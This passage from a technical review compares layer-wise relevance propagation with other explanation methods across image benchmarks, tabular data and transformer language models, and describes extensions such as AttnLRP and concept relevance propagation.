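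Samek, Binder and colleagues, all of whom had helped to develop LRP, introduced this test for photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They divided each photograph into 9-by-9-pixel squares and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections (ImageNet and two sets of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places) and repeated it ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

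LRP had the largest area on all three collections, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of LRP-αβ. Deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's filters in reverse, came closest. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. The study is good evidence that LRP improved on these two early alternatives. Both also use the network's internals, so the study doesn't show whether LRP beats methods that only query the model.

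### Unnatural images and the choice of replacement

A photograph with a hundred squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the image being so unusual. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes heatmaps with grid-like patterns that located the object poorly but did well in a removal test, apparently because the grid of deleted pixels itself disrupted the prediction.

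In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found a related problem with integrated gradients. Its curve fell fastest at first and then levelled off. Replacing 10% of the pixels in a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog removed most of its score but left the photograph looking almost intact. The method had found pixels to which the network was overly sensitive, but not everything that made it recognise the dog. The curves for LRP and occlusion fell more steadily, until no evidence for the class was left. A test that stops early would therefore favour integrated gradients, even though LRP and occlusion could do better in a longer one.

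The choice of replacement values can also change which method scores best. For the loan applicant, the best-scoring heatmap ranks income first if the test replaces inputs with zero, and missed payments first if it replaces them with the average applicant's values.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that for linear models in general, the best method depends on how the test changes the inputs. If the test replaces inputs with zero, the change in output is weight times input, so gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best methods. If it adds random noise to each input, the average change depends only on the weight, and the plain gradient does best. LRP-0 on a linear model gives weight times input, so it would be optimal in the test with zeros but not necessarily with noise.

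They also ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the order changed substantially with the choice of replacement. The reverse test, *insertion*, starts with an image made only of the replacement and restores the most relevant pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. A method can score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data, whether or not it has identified the evidence for the class.

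Samek and colleagues used an inpainting algorithm in their review to fill the gaps realistically. Picard and colleagues found that every existing replacement they tried, including inpainting, either left information behind or made the images too unfamiliar. They propose a blank image optimised for the particular network so that all the features in the second-to-last layer are zero. This gave a better compromise between the two problems, but each network needs its own replacement.

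Others retrain the network on images with the pixels scored as most relevant removed, so that it gets used to the gaps. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, object that this produces a different network for each explanation method. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the correct class, since cutting out a bird may leave a bird-shaped hole.

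Hesse and colleagues instead fine-tune one network on images, half of which are missing a randomly chosen patch. The patch's position is unrelated to the class, so the network can't use it to predict the class. They then remove one patch at a time and calculate the rank correlation between the drop in the logit and the total relevance inside each patch.

Unfamiliarity with altered images can account for part of the accuracy lost when patches are deleted. In their test, deleting the patches whose loss did the most damage lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9% before fine-tuning, and from 76.9% to 54.0% after it. Fine-tuning removed about a third of the original drop, so missing information can't have caused all of it. But the fine-tuned network isn't quite the one people wanted to explain, and the test can't check the detail within a patch.

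This test also can't show whether LRP is better than occlusion, because it treats the effect of deleting each patch as the correct answer, and that effect is what occlusion measures. An occlusion heatmap made with the same patches and replacement would get a perfect score by definition.

### Tasks with a known answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests explanations without altering images. It is the preprint of the visual question study that Sixt and Landgraf later re-examined. Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes of coloured shapes and 39,761 simple questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object matters for each question, and its pixels are known from the software that drew the scene.

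The main measure, *relevance mass accuracy*, is the share of total relevance that falls on the right object. For an object of K pixels, another measure counts how many of the K highest-scoring pixels lie on it. The table gives the mass accuracy for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

| Method | Average share of relevance on the object |
|---|---|
| LRP (z⁺ rule, with the bounded-input rule at the pixels) | 0.85 |
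| Excitation backprop | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided backprop | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 |

The lead over integrated gradients is large, but Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same questions they used to compare them. Someone explaining a real model has no answer key for choosing settings. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference image was black instead of the average colour. Using LRP-ε in every layer also worked very poorly on these images, although Arras and colleagues note that it had worked well on text classifiers and recurrent networks.

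The study also left out LIME, Shapley values and occlusion because the researchers mainly wanted methods that need no extra samples. A high score shows only that a heatmap finds the object in the question, because Sixt and Landgraf's z⁺ heatmaps looked the same for a wrong answer.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) tested 16 explanation methods, including query-only methods such as LIME, as well as LRP, integrated gradients and several approximations of Shapley values. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images and trained networks to tell the classes apart. The shapes had fixed positions in some versions, and moved and rotated in others. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. The three researchers work at Germany's national metrology institute and at TU Berlin, where some of LRP's developers also work.

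No method was best in every setting, and often half or less of the total importance fell on the shapes. With smoothed noise as background, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks. LIME failed in every setting. LRP did best when a convolutional network had to recognise shapes that moved. In that task, on average more than 80% of its relevance fell on the shape, both with independent noise and with photographs as background. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with gradients, reached that level only with independent noise.

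The poor results on smoothed noise are harder to interpret. Suppose pixel A contains part of a shape plus some noise, and pixel B, just outside the shape, contains the same noise. A network that recovers the shape by computing A − B uses pixel B, even though B alone carries no information about the class. Researchers call such an input a *suppressor*, and Clark and colleagues count any importance assigned to it as an error. That makes sense if the goal is to find which pixels carry information about the class, but if the goal is to find what the model uses, a heatmap that marks B is correct. The results with independent noise are a fairer test of faithfulness because neighbouring background pixels can't be used to cancel the noise.

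### LRP in newer comparisons

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, by Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), is the most useful recent benchmark for judging LRP. They did not develop LRP, and they compared three versions of it with the main alternatives on a practical task. They used two networks to check photographs of barley for pink fusarium, a fungal infection, and for "skinned" grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96% accurate.

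The researchers ranked the methods on 12 measures and combined the ranks into an overall score. A method that nearly always comes first scores close to 1. All three LRP versions use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers but differ in the layers below. The table shows each method's position among 14 entries, with its overall score in brackets.

| Method | Pink fusarium | Skinned grains |
|---|---|---|
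| LRP with z⁺ and flat rules | 1st (0.82) | 1st (1.00) |
| LRP with αβ (α = 2) and flat rules | 2nd (0.49) | 4th (0.26) |
| LRP with γ and bounded-input rules | 6th (0.19) | 13th (0.09) |
| SHAP | 3rd (0.47) | 5th (0.25) |
| LIME | 7th (0.15) | 2nd (0.44) |
| Occlusion | 13th (0.08) | 3rd (0.28) |
| Integrated gradients | 10th (0.10) | 8th (0.13) |

One version of LRP ranked first by a clear margin on both tasks, while another ranked second to last on skinned grains. A user who picks the wrong rules can therefore get worse results than with LIME or occlusion. The ranking of the other methods also changed considerably between two defects of the same cereal.

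The winner may not lead by as much on faithfulness, which only two of the 12 measures test. Six test whether a heatmap stays stable when someone rotates, shifts or recolours the image, and another two compare the heatmap with an expert's markings. When Tětková and colleagues removed pixels according to those markings, the score (higher is better) was 0.50 for skinned grains but 0.18 for pink fusarium. The network apparently recognised the infection partly by something the expert hadn't marked, so agreement with the expert is a poor guide to what that network uses.

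Different methods did best in the two faithfulness tests. When the researchers removed single pixels, methods that score each pixel did better than LIME and SHAP, which give one score to a whole segment of the image. When they removed whole segments, LIME and SHAP did best.

A query-only method also does well in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, which compares heatmaps adapted to carry a guarantee against small changes to the image. The method, RISE, covers random parts of the image and records the output each time, so it doesn't need the network's internals. RISE and LRP caused the steepest drop in confidence after the first deletion. They also had the best balance of faithfulness, localisation and robustness in the paper's assessment.

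In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods, not including LRP, on photographs and ten sets of medical images. Occlusion ranked first overall for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and activations from a late layer, ranked first for an ordinary classifier with the same transformer design, so a difference in training alone was enough to change the ranking. On one of the networks, Grad-CAM tied with a version of integrated gradients in the average ranking, although its heatmaps were nearly three times as sensitive to small changes in the image.

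*DeepFaith* (2025) averages each explanation method's rank over ten faithfulness measures, and the order still changes between tasks. Occlusion ranked ahead of integrated gradients on one task (6.5 against 7.6, where lower is better) and far behind on another (10.9 against 5.4). Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, warn that studies with only one or a few measures risk selection bias and can hide such disagreements. The developers' tests have the same limitation. Binder and colleagues' blurring test, for example, used one kind of removal and didn't include occlusion, LIME or Shapley values.

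For tabular data, the evidence mostly concerns query-only methods. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests SHAP and LIME on sets of models for the same data. On a rank-based measure where random scores would get about 0, SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for California house prices. For wine quality the figures were 0.29 and 0.31, so the dataset made far more difference than the method. In a conference abstract, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) report that correlation between inputs affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method, and that LIME got worse most noticeably as the number of inputs grew. A better method could improve on these results, but they don't show that LRP would do so.

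### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap could rank every pixel correctly and still not help anyone predict what the network will do with the next image. In their review, Samek and colleagues describe a direct test in which people try a task, such as spotting the model's mistakes, and the experimenter measures how much better they do with the explanation than without it. Samek and colleagues consider such experiments hard to set up and didn't run one.

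The file size of a heatmap is a rough measure of how easy it is to understand, assuming that people find simpler pictures easier. On VGG-16, occlusion heatmaps averaged 698 bytes, LRP heatmaps 1,828 and integrated gradients heatmaps 5,795. By this measure, occlusion heatmaps were the easiest to read, though they show only rough regions. But a blank picture would have a smaller file than any of them, so file size can't replace an experiment with people.

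*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) assesses 16 common heatmap methods on two clinical tasks that combine several types of medical image, and concludes that they are insufficient for clinical use. So a heatmap that is easy to read or has a good perturbation score won't necessarily help a doctor catch or correct a model's errors.

### When access to the internals helps

Using the network's internals is most justified when the input is large and the explanation needs to be detailed. LRP did better than LIME both on Clark and colleagues' moving shapes and in the single-pixel test on the barley images. LRP shares this advantage with integrated gradients and other gradient methods, which also need access to the network. But access doesn't guarantee the advantage, as the version of LRP that came 13th shows.

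Sometimes access to a network's internals only saves time. Occlusion could also score single pixels, but a 224 by 224 photograph would take over 50,000 queries. At the speed Samek and colleagues measured for occlusion on VGG-16, they would take about two minutes per image, compared with about five milliseconds for LRP.

For regions of an image, methods that only query the model do about as well as those that use its internals, and sometimes better. With 16 patches, 17 queries (one for the whole image and one with each patch missing) measure exactly how removing any one patch changes the output. A heatmap computed from the internals can at best agree with that result. The same is true of a lender's model with 30 inputs, where occlusion takes 31 queries, which is quick on almost any model and doesn't require access to the weights.

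## How does the method work in transformers and language models?

Most of the tests so far used image networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Language models use *transformers*, which also multiply pairs of computed quantities and rescale whole lists of numbers. The basic propagation rule fails at both operations. Researchers have found two main workarounds, which can give the same word quite different scores.

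### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* mixes information between tokens, then a feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. At the end, the model computes a logit for every token that could come next.

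For attention, the model computes three new vectors from each token, called its query, key and value. To update token j, it works out a score z_ji for every token i by multiplying j's query by i's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products (with a fixed scaling). The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

A_ji = exp(z_ji) / Σ_k exp(z_jk)

The output for token j is the weighted average of the values:

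O_j = Σ_i A_ji V_i

Each layer has several of these mechanisms, called heads, side by side.

Transformers also contain *residual connections*, which add the input of a step to its output, and *layer normalization*, which subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

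The existing rules cover much of a transformer. LRP-ε handles the linear steps and the residual additions. A function with one input and one output, such as a ReLU, passes its relevance on unchanged. The existing rules don't cover the products, the softmax or the normalization.

### Where the basic rule breaks

On a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, and these scores sum to the output, a property called conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that attention and layer normalization both break conservation in a transformer.

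Gradient × input scores always add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion. That rate equals the output for a weighted sum, but it is twice the output for a product of two inputs. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the result is 3, but gradient × input assigns 3 to the weight and another 3 to the value, for a total of 6.

In a full attention head, the softmax makes the error less regular. Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on the covariance between the scores and the token vectors if both average zero. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the model computes the scores from those same vectors. Some heads therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

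Layer normalization has the opposite problem. It turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it turns (6, 2) into (1, −1) as well. Growing the inputs in proportion changes nothing, so the gradient × input scores sum to zero. The constant ε makes a slight difference. The fraction of relevance that gets through is

1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + ε)

With a variance of 1 and ε at one millionth, a common setting, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

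The softmax also behaves as if it had a hidden bias. If all N scores are zero, every weight is still 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from the scores.

### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues' solution is to freeze whatever causes the trouble. Once the model has processed the input, they treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. Attention is then an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

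R(V_i) = Σ_j (A_ji V_i / Σ_k A_jk V_k) × R(O_j)

The formula applies to each vector entry separately. In layer normalization, the researchers freeze the division by the standard deviation and leave only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. In the example above, the first output is then (x1 − x2)/2, so its relevance of 1 is split into 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

Programming this takes only a few calls to detach(), which makes the gradient software treat a number as constant. Ordinary gradient × input then gives the new scores. A token's relevance is the sum of the scores for the entries of its vector. The method needs no more computation than plain gradient × input, and usually slightly less because the gradient is simpler.

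*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads in transformers, but did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input. Ali and colleagues tested their rules on film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and images of digits, and reported better results than existing methods on most tasks.

Freezing the attention weights means that queries and keys get no relevance. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the method misses that role.

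### Sharing relevance between the factors

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys too. Their rule for a product gives each factor an equal share, whatever the factors' sizes. This agrees with the Shapley values when zero stands in for a missing factor, since removing either one removes the whole product. For attention, they first divide the relevance among the terms of the weighted average and then halve each term:

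R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) × R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) × R(O_jp)

where p runs over the entries of the vectors. (As in LRP-ε, the denominators also contain a small constant.) The relevance of the weights then goes back through the softmax to the scores:

R(z_ji) = z_ji × (R(A_ji) − A_ji Σ_k R(A_jk))

This is the gradient × input result for the softmax, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because they attribute the missing relevance to the hidden bias. They split each score's relevance equally between query and key, by the same rule as before. For normalization, they derive Ali and colleagues' rule differently, from a Taylor expansion around zero.

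Suppose token C attends to tokens A and B, with scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are single numbers, 4 for A and −4 for B, the output is 3 − 1 = 2.

With frozen attention weights, A gets a relevance of 3, B gets −1 and C gets none. Under AttnLRP, the values of A and B get half of those amounts, 1.5 and −0.5, and their attention weights get the other half. The softmax rule then gives A's score 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1), or about 0.82, and gives B's score nothing. Half of A's score relevance goes to A's key and half to C's query.

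| Token | Frozen weights (Ali and colleagues) | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.91 |
| B | −1 | −0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.82 |

So AttnLRP credits C for looking at A, and 0.18 of the relevance disappears in the softmax.

The loss can be much larger. If B's value were also 4, the output would be 4 however C divided its attention. AttnLRP would correctly assign no relevance to the query and keys, but it would still have sent half the relevance to the attention weights. That half would be lost, so the tokens' scores would sum to 2 instead of 4.

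### Scores on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several models. LLaMA 2-7B classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL answered questions about a passage. For LLaMA, the table shows the area between two perturbation curves, one produced by removing the least relevant tokens first and the other by removing the most relevant first. For the other two models, it shows the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer.

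| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Frozen weights (Ali and colleagues) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
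| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. On LLaMA, it did worse than a random ordering of the tokens. Attention weights are a convenient explanation because the model already computes them, but they leave out the values and the feedforward networks. AtMan suppresses tokens inside the attention mechanism and measures how the output changes.

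AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but on Mixtral, AtMan's highlighted tokens overlapped better with the whole answer (0.83 against 0.72).

The large gap between the two LRP methods on Mixtral probably comes mostly from components outside attention. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose which of its feedforward networks process each token, and those networks multiply computed quantities together. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these components. The gap was only three points on Flan-T5, which lacks them. Missing rules may also have contributed, since early transformer implementations of LRP applied its rules in the attention blocks but not the feedforward ones, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

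Results for an image transformer, ViT-B-16, support the same conclusion. The frozen-weights method scored 2.53 with LRP-ε in the linear layers and 6.06 with LRP-γ. AttnLRP, also with LRP-γ, scored 6.19. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from LRP-γ, an older rule for linear layers. Language models don't seem to need LRP-γ, since Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in the heatmaps for these models and used LRP-ε throughout.

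The researchers included only one purely input-output method, Kernel SHAP, in their comparison. It scored 4.71 on the image transformer, and they considered it too computationally demanding to run on the larger language models. They didn't include simple occlusion.

### An outside comparison with occlusion

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, using BERT-base, a 12-layer language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They had not developed either LRP method. Leave-one-out is another name for occlusion, here with one token masked at a time. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with occlusion and how the method did in a removal test like the one used for LLaMA. SST consists of single sentences and IMDB of full reviews.

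| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Frozen weights (Ali and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On single sentences, freezing the weights agreed with occlusion much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. then switched off the softmax rule in one layer at a time, which improved agreement most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the rule relies too much on local slopes. When several scores are large and similar, the slope poorly predicts the effect of removing one of those tokens.

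In the removal tests on full reviews, both LRP methods scored more than twice as high as occlusion. One likely reason is that reviews repeat themselves. If a reviewer calls a film dull in three different ways, deleting one of them barely changes the model's prediction, so occlusion gives each a low score even though together they determine the prediction. Agreement with occlusion is therefore a doubtful standard for long texts. Here, using the model's internals produced a better ranking than occlusion, which is the simplest way to query the model. Shapley values, which are meant to handle such overlaps, weren't in the comparison. The order of the two LRP methods on IMDB was also the reverse of what Achtibat and colleagues had found with LLaMA, so neither is clearly better for classifying reviews.

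You et al. also found a defect in the equal split: the explanation depends on where the brackets are, even when the function is the same. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a program that computes (2 × 3) × 4 assigns 12 to the last factor and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. Occlusion assigns 24 to every factor in both cases.

To see whether this matters in a trained network, they trained an attention model on handwritten digits. The model had no softmax, so the order of multiplication was arbitrary. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79, and neither set correlated noticeably with occlusion. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this particular rearrangement, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

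In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) object that AttnLRP requires someone to design a rule for each operation. They instead apply integrated gradients separately to the attention and feedforward parts of each layer and combine the results. This conserves a total at each step without special rules, but the user has to choose a reference point. On BERT-base, the reference point chosen for attention largely determined how well the combined scores matched those for the layer as a whole. They did not test whether the scores identify the words behind a prediction.

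### Relevance for word order

Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers need a way to encode each token's position. Older models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. LLaMA and many other recent models rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods assign no relevance to positional information.

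Their rule for position vectors is the usual proportional split. If E_i is the token's own vector and P_i its position vector, the position receives

R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i) × R(E_i + P_i)

entry by entry. For rotations, AttnLRP first sends relevance to the rotated queries and keys, and the position gets half of each. Every layer has its own position score, and the final score for a token adds these to the relevance of the token itself.

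Bakish and colleagues compared this only with AttnLRP. Their error measure is how far the model's output moves as they add or remove tokens in order of relevance, and lower is better. The table shows the version that adds tokens.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
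| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The gains range from 3% to 39% but are small on a second measure, the area under the activation curve. For next-word prediction, this area rose from 0.559 to 0.562. On image transformers, the new scores were better at identifying patches that could be removed safely, but in half of the comparisons they were slightly worse at finding the patches that mattered most. The method still needs only about one backward pass.

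Surprisingly, position scores alone do about as well as AttnLRP, and sometimes better. One possible explanation is that position carries a lot of the evidence. Another is that Bakish and colleagues discard all negative contributions before summing the scores over layers. When they left out this step on LLaMA 2, the area under the activation curve fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how they add up the scores. Discarding negatives also means that the final scores don't sum to the output and can't show evidence against it, even though the earlier rules conserve relevance.

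### One set of rules for any architecture

Published software for AttnLRP supports a few model families, including LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and needs a modified copy of the model's code for each. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid these modifications with DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays, instead of rules for whole layers. DynamicLRP works back through the *computation graph*, in which software already records every operation a model performs in order to compute gradients.

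The computation graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software doesn't keep a or b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two terms. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder (a "promise") at that point and continues down the graph until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute a and b. Then it fills in the missing relevance.

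DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. This shows that DynamicLRP can run on these models, but not that its scores are good. Lee and Millan Arias measured faithfulness on only four of the models.

- On question answering, the top-scoring token lay in the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.
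- On the image transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP at 1.46 in a removal test, far ahead of integrated gradients at 0.10. It processed 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB.
- On VGG-16, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, a standard LRP package, and was slower (21.8 images per second against 29.4).

In the ViT test, DynamicLRP handled attention much as Ali and colleagues do, skipping the softmax and sending relevance only through the final multiplication. This fits the earlier finding that the softmax rule adds little on image transformers.

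The choice of rule for each operation matters more when the method works with single operations. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate addition by dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. This division, which Bach and colleagues used in their counterexample, can give a positive score to a term that lowers the output. The bracket problem raised by You and colleagues could also matter more here, since two programmers can write the same layer with different sequences of operations.

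### Changing relevance while the model writes

Models that take images or sound as well as text sometimes describe things that aren't there. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to check how much such models rely on the picture. Across 100 questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects in photographs, the image tokens received only 10% of the relevance, and the text received the rest.

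They then tried to change this during generation. (Their method is called LIME, but has nothing to do with the older LIME.) For each new token, it does the following:

1. Compute the relevance of every input token to the token the model is about to produce.
2. Adjust the keys and values slightly so that more relevance falls on the image or sound, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.
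3. Repeat the adjustment, seven times in the main experiments, then produce the token and discard the changes.

The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. On its MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best of five competing methods. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, improved from 85.3% to 86.4%. In a test with sounds, Qwen2-Audio-7B improved from 56.2% to 63.4% when the absent sounds were chosen at random.

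Captions also improved. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. But the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell too, from 75.2% to 72%, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. Qwen2.5-VL's captions mentioned absent objects less often without leaving out more real ones.

Allouche and Keshet also ran a useful control. They kept the procedure the same but changed which tokens it favoured.

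| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More relevance on random tokens | 83.4% |
| More relevance on the image | 90.4% |
| More relevance on the object in question | 92.1% |
| Less relevance on the image | 82.7% |
| Less relevance on the object in question | 79.8% |

If AttnLRP scores had no connection with what the model uses, pushing them up or down shouldn't change accuracy in such an orderly way. This evidence differs from that of a removal test because the picture stays intact. However, the correct answer to every question in the control was "yes", so anything that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would also have raised accuracy. The control also doesn't show whether a simpler score, such as gradient × input, could steer the model equally well.

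The method takes a lot of compute. Each adjustment requires differentiating the relevance computation itself, and the model has to make all seven adjustments for every token it generates.

### Long answers

LRP explains one number at a time. For a classification or a next-word prediction, the choice of number is obvious. But an answer of 500 tokens has 500 logits, one for each generated token, and explaining them separately takes 500 backward passes. Summing the logits first would take only one pass, but would mix the reasons for the important words with the reasons for words like "the" and "of".

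Models that reason at length before answering are harder to explain because their own reasoning becomes part of the input to their conclusion. Relevance for the conclusion could fall mostly on the last line of that reasoning. That result may be accurate and still not show the user which part of the question mattered. To find out, the user would have to explain that line too, then the lines it depended on, and errors could build up with each step.

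The experiments described here don't test this. Achtibat and colleagues explained classifications, next words and answers found in a passage, and Bakish and colleagues used similar tasks. Allouche and Keshet limited yes-or-no answers to 20 tokens and captions to 150. The largest model in these studies was Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion parameters. The later studies used language models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

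## Can relevance identify the internal parts that matter?

Relevance propagation gives every hidden unit a score on its way to the input, but a heatmap shows only the input scores. In the two-input network, LRP-0 gave the hidden units relevances of 6 and −1 before it reached x1 and x2. Someone who wants to know which parts of a network were responsible for a decision can stop at the hidden units and read their scores.

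A hidden unit's relevance depends on the layers above it but not on those below. It has therefore passed through fewer layers than relevance at the input, which matters under the z⁺ rule because passing through layers makes explanations for different classes look alike. But a hidden unit's score is useful only if someone can work out what the unit responds to, and if the output would change without it.

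### One concept at a time

A heatmap that highlights a bird's head doesn't show whether the network used the colour of the eye, its shape or the stripe next to it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tried to separate these. Their method, CRP, runs the usual backward pass down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit there to zero except the one of interest, and continues to the pixels. If θ is the set of units to keep, unit j sends unit i

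(a_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j if j is in θ, and 0 otherwise

In the two-input network, keeping only h1 or only h2 separates the two effects that cancel at x1. In an image network, the part to keep is usually a *channel*, one filter applied at every position of the image.

Researchers traditionally work out what a channel represents by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel received the most relevance for a given class. For one channel of VGG-16 and the class "dog", these images showed fur.

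The two choices can differ because a channel's activation doesn't depend on what later layers do with it. Four channels in another version of VGG-16 looked redundant because they all responded to buttons and keys, but their relevance differed. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed for "laptop". The fourth channel mattered little for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard".

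Achtibat and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, which few studies of heatmaps do. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the picture. Participants saw an explanation and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correctly saw an influence | Correctly ruled one out |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
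| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The people who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident, while CRP got the lowest rating for clarity. This is good evidence that knowing what a channel responds to helps people check a suspicion. It doesn't show that people would have found the border on their own, because the experimenters told them what to look for.

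If the lower layers use the z⁺ rule, the conditional heatmaps for two channels that cover the same part of an image should tend to look alike, for the same reason that heatmaps for two classes do. The example images don't have this weakness, because their selection depends only on relevance at the channel itself.

### Circuits and activation patching

Researchers who study language models often look for a *circuit*, a small set of internal parts, with the connections between them, that performs a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test a proposed circuit by replacing the activation of every other part with its average over a dataset. Let m(C) be the model's score on the task when only the circuit runs normally, m(M) the score of the whole model, and m(∅) the score with everything averaged. Then

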